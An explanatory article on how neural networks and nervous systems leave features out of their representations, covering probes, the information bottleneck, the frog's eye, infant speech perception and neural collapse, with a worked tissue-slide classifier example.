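# Tunnel Vision in Learned Representations: What They Leave Out and How That Fails When Conditions Change

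## What does it mean for a representation to leave something out?

A perceiving system, whether a brain or a neural network, turns its raw input into an internal description, called a *representation*, and acts on that. In a neural network, the representation is a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, which the network computes for each input. The vector reflects only some properties of the input, and which ones it reflects depends largely on the task and the examples the network learned from. *Tunnel vision* is a failure in which the representation keeps the properties that served its training task and loses others that later turn out to matter.

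The similar term *tunnel effect* refers to a specific finding. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the later layers of some image classifiers compress their representations and make them less useful for unfamiliar data. Tunnel vision is the general pattern, whatever its cause and wherever it arises in the system.

### The tissue-slide classifier

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to label photographs of tissue slides "tumour" or "no tumour". Each slide holds a thin slice of tissue, stained so that the cells show up under a microscope. In the training slides, cell shape predicts the label. Stain colour never varies, because one laboratory prepares every slide by the same recipe. One type of cell indicates a tumour that can't be detected from cell shape alone, but it appears in only 1 slide in 10,000.

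Cell shape, stain colour and the presence of the rare cell are *features*, properties of the input that a representation may or may not encode. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the word about as loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. The *readout* is the last step, which turns the vector into an answer. Often it is a single linear layer, which multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The readout has no access to the slide, so it can use only the information in the vector.

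The *training distribution* is the population from which the training examples come, including how often each kind of example turns up. Here it consists of one hospital's slides, all in one colour, with the rare cell at its rate of 1 in 10,000. A *distribution shift* is any difference between that population and the inputs the system meets later. The slide classifier will face three of them:

- The laboratory changes supplier, and the slides arrive in a new stain.
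- Someone uploads an image that is not a slide at all, such as a photograph of a corridor.
- A clinic adopts the classifier for a group of patients in whom the rare cell is common.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, formally distinguishes the new stain from the new patients. It treats all the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution and weight. In *domain generalisation*, the test domains had zero weight in training, as with a stain the network was not trained on. In *subpopulation shift*, the domains stay the same and only their weights change, as when a rare group of patients becomes a common one. The boundary is not sharp. *WILDS* mentions the awkward case of a domain that is present in training at a very low frequency, and a cell type that appears once in 10,000 slides would be an example. The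 corridor photograph fits neither kind of shift, because neither class label applies to it.

In pathology, slides stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes for diagnosis, look different between laboratories and even within one. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, tested 306 models that look for a genetic marker in bowel tumours. They ran every model on slides from the same 738 patients, first in the original colours and then recoloured to imitate four other staining conditions. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The steadiest model's score differed by 0.007 between its best and worst conditions, and the least steady model's by 0.079. More accurate models were only slightly steadier (the correlation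 was −0.22), so a good score on familiar slides is poor evidence that a model will score well on slides with unfamiliar staining.

### Answering correctly and noticing the unfamiliar

Inputs that differ systematically from the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) gives an example from driving. A model trained in sunny weather should still recognise a car in snow, which is called *OOD generalisation*. If the model has never had a label for deer, it should reject a deer instead of forcing it into a known class, which is called *OOD detection*. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses labels to distinguish the two cases. The system should answer correctly when the input's appearance changes but the old labels still apply, and it should make no prediction when the input belongs to a new class.

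The slide classifier should generalise to the new stain and the new patients, because those slides still either show a tumour or don't. It should detect that the corridor image isn't a slide at all.

The two demands can conflict over the same feature. If the network computes the same vector whatever the stain, a new stain cannot change its answer, which is excellent for generalisation. But no check on that vector could reveal that the stain has changed. Similarly, features that all slides share, such as their general texture and tint, cannot help to separate tumours from healthy tissue, but they would help to distinguish the corridor from a slide. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) calls such properties *domain features*. The features that mark an image as an X-ray do not help with the diagnosis, but they do help to detect an image that is not an X-ray. The paper also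 gives the example of Barney, the purple television dinosaur, whom a classifier might label a dinosaur because the colour purple is not useful for its task.

An omission is therefore a defect only when a task needs the missing information. A feature that never varied in training is also different from one the network has learned to ignore. Stain colour did not vary in the hospital's slides, so training did not push the network either to track it or to become insensitive to it. Under a new stain, the vector may stay the same, or it may shift in an unintended way that the readout wrongly registers as a change in cell shape.

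### Information and how to read it

*Mutual information* gives "carries" and "leaves out" a more exact meaning. Written I(X;Z), it is the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses the example of savannah photographs, each with or without a lion. A photograph can give at most one bit of information about whether a lion is present. If half the photographs contain lions and you can always tell from the vector whether one is present, the mutual information between lion and vector is one bit. If the vectors have the same distribution with and without a lion, it is zero.

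Mutual information depends on the population of inputs as well as on the network. In the hospital's slides, a vector that perfectly revealed the rare cell would supply only about 0.0015 bits per slide on average, because the cell is nearly always absent. In a clinic where half the slides contain the cell, the same vector would supply a full bit. Stain colour is constant across the training slides, so its mutual information with anything is zero there, even if the network would faithfully register a different colour. Any test for stain colour therefore needs slides in which the stain varies. Lee and colleagues argue that, in general, a claim that a network represents a feature means little until it names the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

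A representation can also contain information that is hard to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed as a page of raw hexadecimal code. The page contains more information than the picture, but no human could recognize the lion from it in time to escape. They use a *linear probe* to measure how easily information can be read. A researcher freezes the trained network, records the vector h that it computes for each of many labelled inputs, and fits a simple classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) to predict a chosen property. Alain and Bengio compare the probe to a thermometer because fitting it changes only W and b, not the network. To probe the slide classifier for the rare cell, a researcher would collect slides with and without the cell, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest.

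### Absent, faint or unused

When a classifier fails on the new patients, saying that it "did not represent" the rare cell can mean three different things, each requiring a different repair.

**The feature may be absent.** Slides with and without the rare cell then produce the same distribution of vectors, so the mutual information between the cell's presence and the vector is zero. No probe or new readout can do better than chance. Only changing the network itself or adding a second source of information can help. Accuracy is misleading here because a probe that always predicts "no rare cell" is right on 99.99% of the hospital's slides, so the test set needs comparable numbers of both kinds of slide.

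A network's representations can retain a feature that did not help in training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the resulting representations. Stain colour in the hospital's slides likewise could not help in training, so whether the classifier's vectors carry it has to be measured.

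**The feature may be present but faint**, moving the vector much less than other features do. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated this by passing pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, but even in much wider networks the two numbers accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the vectors. When they instead trained the network to report the numbers, with a penalty on large weights, the share rose to 99%.

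A faint feature needs large readout weights to affect the answer, and large weights also amplify any noise in the same direction. A linear probe can find such a feature with enough labelled examples but may miss it with too few. This is a serious limit for the rare cell, because 50,000 slides from the hospital would contain about five positive examples. Some researchers therefore report how much data a probe needs as well as its accuracy.

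**The feature may be present but unused.** The vector encodes the feature, but the readout gives it little or no weight, so a linear probe can recover it even when the system's own answers are wrong. *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark on industrial machinery, includes an example with the language model Qwen3-4B. A linear probe on the frozen model predicted with 0.83 accuracy whether a machine had a fault, but the model answered unreliably when asked the same yes-or-no question about the same test items. A better readout may be enough to fix such cases.

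A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found. The probe may have picked up what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. To establish use, researchers have to alter the feature inside the network and watch the output. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), with a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They added a vector to the network's internal state, intended to flip the ownership of one disc, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, so the network was evidently using the information.

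### Why a failed linear probe does not prove absence

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had earlier drawn a mistaken conclusion from linear probes on the same Othello network. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained the network only on sequences of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. They then fitted linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate never fell below 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. A small non-linear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, so the information was present even though the linear probes had largely missed it. Li and colleagues concluded that it had no simple linear form.

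That was only partly right. Nanda and colleagues kept the network and the linear probe but labelled discs "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. Accuracy rose above 99%, showing that the network had already been recording ownership. Black discs are "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's, so colour depends on the combination of ownership and turn, and no weighted sum of the two can produce it.

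Lee and Kondor (2026) isolated the same obstacle in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They took two quantities a and b, each either +1 or −1, and embedded them in a vector of 64 numbers. The feature to recover was whether a equals b. A linear probe scored 0.501, about chance, even though the vector contained all the information needed. A probe that could also multiply entries together scored 1.000, because the product ab is +1 exactly when a equals b.

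When a linear probe fails, a more powerful one may learn the task for itself or memorise its training examples. A feature can then seem present even though the network never made it available in any useful form. Belinkov describes a check devised by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe again on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. The difference tends to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. The fault probe in *FactoryBench* passed this check, with a difference of 0.34.

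## Why must brains and machines leave most of their input out?

If a feature is absent from a representation, later processing of that representation can't recover it, so it matters why features go missing. Sometimes the system has no room for them, and sometimes it has plenty of room but training gave it no reason to use that room. A bigger network might solve the first problem but not the second.

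### What a later step cannot restore

The part of a network that computes the representation is the *encoder*. It turns an input X into a vector Z, and later layers turn Z into something else, T. Let F be any feature of the input, such as the presence of the rare cell. The *data processing inequality* states that

I(F;T) ≤ I(F;Z),

provided that T depends on the input only through Z. The proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that Z and T together give about F:

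I(F;Z) + I(F;T|Z) = I(F;T) + I(F;Z|T).

The vertical bar means "given", so I(F;T|Z) is the number of bits T adds about F once Z is known. It is zero because the network computes T from Z alone. The last term on the right can't be negative, so T gives at most as much information about F as Z does.

The same reasoning applies to the encoder. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of compression in machine learning, explains that no representation can convey more about the label Y than the original signal does. Processing can still make information easier to use. A program that decodes the hexadecimal page back into a picture of a lion adds no information, but it could let the reader recognize the lion in time to escape.

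The inequality stops applying when there is a second route from the input, such as a connection that skips the encoder or a second laboratory test on the same tissue. Prior knowledge does not provide a second route. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face fills in details that are typical of faces. The result may look convincing, but all its information about this particular face comes from the blurred photograph and the software's general knowledge.

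### Spending three bits on four features

*Rate-distortion theory*, which goes back to Claude Shannon, describes the best a code can do when it has too few bits to record everything. For a chosen measure of error, it gives the smallest I(X;Z) that keeps the average error below a given level.

Suppose an input consists of four independent features, A to D. Each follows a bell curve around zero, with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. The encoder may use 3 bits per input, and the aim is to reconstruct all four values with the smallest total squared error. With no bits for a feature, the best guess is its average, and the expected error equals its variance. With R bits, the smallest possible error is the variance divided by 4^R, so each further bit cuts the error to a quarter. (R can be a fraction, because the formula describes codes that handle long runs of inputs together.)

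The first bit given to A reduces its error from 16 to 4. A second bit reduces it by another 3, to 1, and the first bit given to B also reduces error by 3. A bit given to C would reduce error by only 0.75. The best code therefore gives A two bits, B one bit, and C and D none.

Now suppose the variance of C rises to 16. The old code still leaves out C, so its error on C also rises to 16. A code redesigned for the new variances has a much lower error with the same 3 bits.

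| Feature | Old variance | Old bits | Old error | New variance | New error, old code | Redesigned bits | New error, redesigned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.52 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.33 | 2.52 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 3 | 3.25 | | 18.25 | 3 | 7.81 |

The total error rises by 15. About 4.6 of that is unavoidable with 3 bits, because the input has become more variable. The other 10.4 comes from still dividing the bits according to the old variances.

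A code could divide its bits in the redesigned way from the start, to guard against a change in conditions. But that would raise the error under the old conditions from 3.25 to at least 5.4. Nothing in the old data would justify the increase, so an encoder tuned only to those data will not divide its bits this way. A budget of 6 bits would ease the trade-off, because the best code would then record C, giving the features 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits.

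The example also assumes that an error of a given size is equally bad in every feature. In rate-distortion theory, someone has to choose the measure of error in advance, and that choice determines which features count. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, regard this as the theory's main weakness.

### What a label requires

A classifier need not reconstruct its input at all. It only has to predict a label, which calls for a different standard. A representation Z is *sufficient* for the label Y if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label:

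I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

To estimate a coin's bias from ten tosses, for example, you need only the number of heads. There are 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible counts, and the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. The full sequence is also sufficient, but it keeps the order unnecessarily. A *minimal* sufficient representation keeps only what sufficiency requires, so you can compute it from any other sufficient representation, and none of those has a smaller I(X;Z).

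For the slide classifier, a minimal sufficient representation is the probability of a tumour given the slide. Two slides with the same probability would get the same vector, even if one came from a child and the other from an old man. The vector would contain information about age only to the extent that age affects the chance of a tumour. This representation is ideal for predicting tumours but may be nearly useless for predicting anything else.

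The representation would keep the rare cell, since it reveals tumours that cell shape can't. But almost every slide implies a slightly different probability, and an exactly sufficient representation would have to preserve all of those differences, however small. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Tishby and colleagues turned to a trade-off because most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient representation.

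### The information bottleneck

In the *information bottleneck*, the encoder minimises

L = I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits Z retains about the input, and the second contains the number of bits Z provides about the label. The constant β is the maximum number of extra bits about the input worth retaining to gain one bit about the label. At β = 0, the best encoder maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the best encoder preserves finer distinctions that help predict the label.

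Tishby and colleagues derived the form of the best encoder:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label probabilities given the input x differ from those given the code z. Inputs tend to share a code when they give similar label probabilities, even if they look very different. For example, a speech encoder can discard the sound of the speaker's voice if Y is the transcript, but if Y is the speaker's identity, it must keep the voice and can discard many of the words.

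The method also takes the joint distribution of inputs and labels as given, so a feature's worth depends on how common it is. Suppose that cell shape leaves a 10% chance of a tumour on some slides, but that the rare cell, where present, makes a tumour certain. At the hospital's rate of 1 in 10,000, recording whether the cell is present takes 0.00147 bits per slide and gives 0.00033 bits about the label. With β = 3, that is too little to justify recording it, and the best encoder drops the cell. In a clinic where half of these slides contain the cell, and it still makes a tumour certain, recording it takes 1 bit and gives 0.76 bits about the label, so the same β favours keeping it.

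Stain colour, which never varies in the hospital's slides, adds nothing to either term, so the objective does not determine how the encoder will treat a new stain. (The theorem in *Domain Feature Collapse* concerns features of this kind.)

All of this describes an ideal encoder. Whether brains or trained networks behave like one is an empirical question.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much of the information that reaches the human senses ends up in behaviour. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's 6 million cones can transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second. An expert typist produces two five-character words a second. English is so predictable that each character supplies only about 1 bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. The ratio of input to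 output is therefore about 100 million.

People take in information slowly even when they don't have to move, so slow fingers don't explain the gap. In one contest, a player studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. Specifying one arrangement out of all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second while he was only looking. Record holders at memorising binary digits manage about 5 bits per second, and those who memorise packs of cards about 18. Reading and speech reach roughly 30 to 45, which barely reduces a gap of a factor of 100 million.

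Part of the reduction happens inside the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and Zheng and Meister put their combined capacity at 100 megabits per second or less, under a tenth of what the cones can supply. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language and perception, cites a lower estimate of about 10 megabits per second, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The eye can make some of this reduction without losing information, because neighbouring cones receive similar light and their signals partly repeat each other. The brain also has a reason to limit how much it transmits, since Xie and Alanwar report that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

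The figure of 10 bits per second counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, so it does not show that the brain throws away all but one bit in 100 million. Striking a key harder, for example, does not change the text, so it is not counted, although the brain had to control the finger. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts the measurements but argues that they leave room for a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, whose size nobody has yet established. Xie and Alanwar describe an objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who hold that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for the limit convincing for conscious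 tasks.

Behaviour can greatly underestimate what a brain represents. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to 50,000 neurons at once while mice viewed patterns at different angles. They estimated the angle from a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, fitted much like a linear probe on a network. The neural activity was precise enough to distinguish angles 0.35 degrees apart, whereas mice in behavioural tests needed a difference of about 29 degrees. Stringer and colleagues concluded that later stages of processing limit the animal's judgements. The mice did not use the more precise information in their visual cortex for that task, although they may use it for something else.

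People also change what they select from moment to moment. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister gives the example of a driver who glances from the rear-view mirror to the speedometer, each of which requires a different 10 bits. By the data processing inequality, a later stage can switch between them only if the earlier stages still supply both, or if the eyes move to take in new input. So the ratio of 100 million mostly measures selection for the current task, which a driver can reverse within a second. The ratio is weak evidence of permanent omission, the kind that matters when conditions change.

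### The frog and the motionless fly

Frogs seem to be a clearer case. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) observed in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve among food that does not move but will leap at almost any small moving object. To find out what signals the eye sends to the brain, they placed a metal hemisphere in front of the eye, moved objects across the inside with magnets, and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve.

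The fibres fell into four groups, which responded to sharp contrasts, small convex objects, moving edges and general dimming, rather than transmitting a point-by-point copy of the image. All four worked almost regardless of how bright the scene was. A fibre from the convexity group might respond to an area about 7 degrees wide. It did not respond when the experimenters moved a dark square of 8 degrees through that area with one side in front, but it responded strongly when they moved the square corner first. A pattern of dots moving as a whole had little effect, but a single dot moving against the others produced as strong a response as if it were alone, which would be useful to an animal that eats flies.

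So the frog's eye keeps what usually matters to a frog and drops much of the rest, but this only partly explains the starvation. The contrast fibres kept firing when an edge entered their area and stopped. If the experimenters switched the light off and on again, the firing resumed, although nothing had moved. The convexity fibres also kept responding to a small object that had come to rest, but after a tenth of a second of darkness they stopped responding to it and did not resume. The optic nerve therefore carries some information about motionless things, though the signal best suited to detecting a motionless fly is easily lost. Some of the frog's failure must arise in the brain, which does not use the remaining signals to catch food.

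The frog does use stationary objects for other purposes, so the popular summary that frogs see only moving things is too strong. *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates*, a review of animal consciousness, describes the neuroscientist David Ingle's work on two visual pathways in frogs. Frogs use one to catch prey and escape from looming objects, and the other to get around barriers.

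The general finding about the eye has held up better. *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish* (Semmelhack et al., 2014) describes retinal nerve fibres that respond selectively to prey-like stimuli, which suggests that selection begins before the signal reaches the brain. The brain cannot use features dropped this early for any later task unless other fibres carry them.

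### More precision for common stimuli

Evolution tuned the frog's eye to the things frogs encounter. The theory of *efficient coding* generalises this, holding that a nervous system with limited resources should represent common stimuli more precisely than rare ones.

A simple model shows why a system with limited capacity favors common stimuli. Suppose the system has N neurons to divide among several kinds of stimulus. Kind s occurs with probability p(s) and gets n(s) neurons, and the information gained when it appears grows with the logarithm of n(s). The average information is the sum of p(s) log n(s), up to a constant. With N fixed, this sum is largest when n(s) = N p(s). A stimulus three times as common as another gets three times as many neurons, and one that never occurs gets none. Other assumptions give other proportions, but common stimuli get more neurons in all the usual versions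 of the model.

Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than slanted ones in natural scenes, and people and many animals judge their angles more precisely. In the mouse visual cortex, more neurons respond to these orientations, and the responses are stronger. *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* reviews this evidence and reports that mice also perceive these orientations better. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which neurons are allocated in proportion to the probability of each stimulus, and note that the same principle predicted several perceptual biases that researchers could not otherwise explain.

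In this theory, as in the rate-distortion example, the allocation is best on average for the population of stimuli that shaped it. If slanted edges suddenly became the most common, the old allocation would fit poorly, even with the same number of neurons. People who search images also tend to miss targets that seldom appear, although that failure may have other causes.

### Speech sounds that infants stop distinguishing

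Learning can change perception within a year. In a 1984 experiment, Janet Werker and Richard Tees tested infants from English-speaking families on pairs of consonants that differ in Hindi or in Nthlakampx, an Indigenous language of Canada, but not in English. Most infants could tell the sounds apart at six to eight months, but few could at ten to twelve months.

Xie and Alanwar describe a similar result for the English sounds *r* and *l*, which do not distinguish words in Japanese. Between roughly seven and eleven months, Japanese infants became worse at telling them apart, and American infants became better. The American infants' improvement rules out a general decline with age. Tishby and colleagues had earlier noted in passing that the parts of a sound that are relevant to a listener depend partly on the speech they heard early in life.

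An infant learning Japanese does not need the difference between *r* and *l* to identify Japanese words, so a representation that merges the two sounds is sufficient for that task. The merger becomes a handicap only if the child later learns English.

Adults can recover part of the distinction. Logan, Lively and Pisoni (1991) trained Japanese adults on English words that differ only in *r* and *l*, spoken by several people, and told them after each answer whether they were right. They improved, including on words they had not practised. In similar later studies, much of the gain lasted for months, though trained listeners usually remained less accurate than native speakers.

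This recovery shows that the ear still transmits the difference, but not where in the brain the difference had become hard to use, since training may change early stages of processing as well as late ones. Adult brains can change their early stages to some degree. Xie and Alanwar report that learning to read alters the visual cortex, including its first area, and that most of these changes also appear in people who learn to read as adults.

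Children who grow up with two languages can learn the contrasts of both, with brains the same size as those of children who learn one. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't convincingly explain the infants' loss. Children who learn one language apparently don't need the extra contrast, although their brains could have accommodated it.

### Do trained networks compress?

Tishby later proposed that deep networks approximate the information bottleneck even when they are not explicitly trained to. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) in the layers of small networks during training. They reported that the layers first gained information about the label and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of the usual training method, which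 adjusts the network on small random batches of examples, and argued that compression helps networks generalise. If they were right, tunnel vision would be a direct by-product of successful learning.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed nearly every part of this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. Their main objection concerned the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its total input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had used the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and +1. To estimate the information, they divided the range from −1 to +1 into small intervals and treated values in the same interval as equal.

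Estimating information by sorting a unit's outputs into intervals can make a network appear to compress its input. If two inputs drive a tanh unit to totals of 3 and 5, its outputs are 0.995 and 0.9999. These fall into the same interval, so the difference doesn't show up in the estimate. Training tends to increase the weights, which pushes more units into the flat regions of tanh and lowers the estimated information. The more common ReLU function leaves positive totals such as 3 and 5 unchanged. Saxe and colleagues found no general compression phase with ReLU, although the networks still generalised. They also found compression in tanh networks trained without random batches, which undermined the proposal that random batches cause it.

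*Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) summarizes the critique as saying that the original results were specific to their set-up. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that Saxe and colleagues had missed the compression because their estimates of mutual information were too weak. Goldfeld and colleagues later explained much of the dispute by arguing that the measurements had picked up a geometric change, in which the vectors for similar inputs move closer together. In a network without noise, vectors that move closer together can remain distinct, so the change need not destroy any information, though it can make the differences between them faint.

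Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, the networks compressed the irrelevant part, even when their total information about the input kept rising. A network can therefore develop tunnel vision without its total information falling, so measuring the total doesn't show which features the network keeps.

### Classifying without discarding

Invertible networks answer a different question: whether a network has to lose anything at all before its readout. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built one for image classification in *i-RevNet* (2018). Each step divides the current vector into two halves, a and b, and computes

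a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary stack of layers. Anyone who knows a′ and b′ can undo the step, because b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′). This works even if F itself can't be undone. Where other networks shrink the image, i-RevNet rearranges its pixels into a deeper stack of smaller images, so the quantity of numbers does not fall.

The network classified photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, about as accurately as comparable networks without this restriction. At every stage before the final readout, its representation held enough information to reconstruct the photograph. So an encoder does not have to discard information to reach high accuracy on a hard task or to generalise to new images of the same kind.

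Even in an invertible network, the readout discards almost all of the input. A choice among 1,000 categories contains at most 10 bits, while a raw colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits. Invertibility ensures that no feature is lost before the readout, but a feature may still be faint, hard to read or unused.

### Which omissions does capacity force?

Invertibility also requires a very wide representation, about 150,000 numbers for a photograph of that size. Most encoders output far fewer. A vector of 512 numbers, stored with 16 bits each, holds 8,192 bits. Xie and Alanwar cite a language model that compressed small pieces of ImageNet photographs to 43% of their raw size without loss. At that rate a whole photograph would need some 500,000 bits, and the vector could hold less than 2% of them. Much of the remainder is pixel noise that nobody would miss, but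 an encoder with so little capacity must lose information however it is trained.

Capacity does not determine which 2% is kept. If the slide classifier used a vector of this size, it could record the stain as one of 256 colours with 8 bits, and the presence of the rare cell with a single bit. Both would fit easily into 8,192 bits, along with all the information about cell shape that the network needs. If either is missing, lack of space is an unlikely reason. Training on the hospital's slides gave almost no reward for recording the cell and none for recording the stain, and a larger vector would not change that.

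## Where in a trained network does information disappear?

A network's first layers can encode a feature that fades before the readout. In a plain stack of layers, the data processing inequality means later layers can't restore lost information, so researchers can look for the layer where the loss happens. Mutual information is hard to measure directly, as the dispute over compression showed, so most of the evidence comes from linear probes and the geometry of the vectors.

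### Why training on labels pulls a class together

Training adjusts a network to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for a classifier is the *cross-entropy*, −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The readout computes a score s for each class, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k).

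With two classes, the loss depends only on the gap between the scores. Suppose the network classifies two tumour slides correctly, with gaps of 2 and 5. The first has p = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, and the second has p = 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. Wider gaps would lower both losses, so training keeps changing the network after it has stopped making mistakes. The push on each vector is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about 18 times as strong for the first slide. Both pushes point in the same direction, towards the readout's weights for "tumour" and away from those for "no tumour". The first slide's gap therefore tends to catch up with the second's, and scores within the class become more alike.

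The two slides could still differ in every direction that the readout ignores. But training usually includes *weight decay*, a small penalty on large weights, which indirectly penalizes large vectors too. Suppose the network could place each slide's vector anywhere, with a penalty that grows with the vector's squared length. Two tumour slides have vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1). The readout uses only the first number, and the second tracks the patient's age. Moving both vectors to their average, (3, 0), leaves the loss unchanged and reduces each squared length from 10 to 9.

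The same reasoning works for any number of slides. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the vector, so the loss at the average of several points never exceeds the average of their losses. The squared length of the average is also smaller than the average of their squared lengths, unless the points already coincide. Loss and squared length are therefore lowest together when every tumour slide sits at a single point. Age disappears because separating slides by age would add squared length without reducing the loss. A real network can't place its vectors freely, so this collapse is a tendency, not a guaranteed outcome.

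Training pulls the vectors for slides with the rare cell in the same way, since these slides are also labelled "tumour". The network could classify all of them correctly and still produce vectors that barely distinguish them from other tumours. That would matter if a clinic later wanted to know which tumours contain the cell.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far real classifiers go in this direction. They trained three standard types of network on seven image datasets, and continued well past the point where the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this late phase they observed a pattern with four parts, which they named *neural collapse*:

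- In the last layer before the readout, the vectors of each class converge to the class average.
- The class averages spread out as evenly as possible, at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to each other. Three classes form an equilateral triangle. With C classes the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes means about 96 degrees.
- The readout's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
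- The readout ends up choosing whichever class average is nearest.

C points arranged like this span only C − 1 directions, however long the vector is. A fully collapsed ten-class network with vectors of 512 numbers would use nine directions, and the slide classifier, with two classes, would use one. Its vectors would then hold nothing else about the slide, including the domain features that could reveal an unfamiliar kind of image.

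Few networks collapse each class to a single point. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse starts before the training error reaches zero and increases gradually. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reports that inspection of trained networks, and of the brain area that primates use to recognise objects, does not support complete collapse. Some variation within classes remains, and a probe may be able to read it.

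Papyan and colleagues regarded collapse as beneficial. In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on test images was higher at the end of training than when the training error first reached zero. The gains were small, with a median of 0.35 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen the training settings that gave the best final accuracy. One network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. The networks also became harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image.

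These test images belonged to the same classes as the training images, so the gains are not evidence about features that only a new task would need. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) examined new tasks and found several settings in which networks that had collapsed further on their training data did worse, both on ordinary test images and when reused for another task.

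### Counting the directions in use

To compare layers, researchers need to measure in how many directions each layer's vectors vary substantially. They record the vectors that a layer computes for many inputs and find the perpendicular directions along which those vectors vary, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The ordinary rank counts every direction with nonzero variance. In practice, noise gives nearly every direction some variance, so the rank is rarely informative.

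Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Applied to the variances, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), with p_i = λ_i / Σ_j λ_j.

Each p_i is one direction's share of the total variance. The result is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and equals the ordinary rank if the variance is spread evenly. For example:

- Ten directions with 10% of the variance each have an effective rank of 10.
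- One direction with 91% and nine with 1% each have an effective rank of 1.65.

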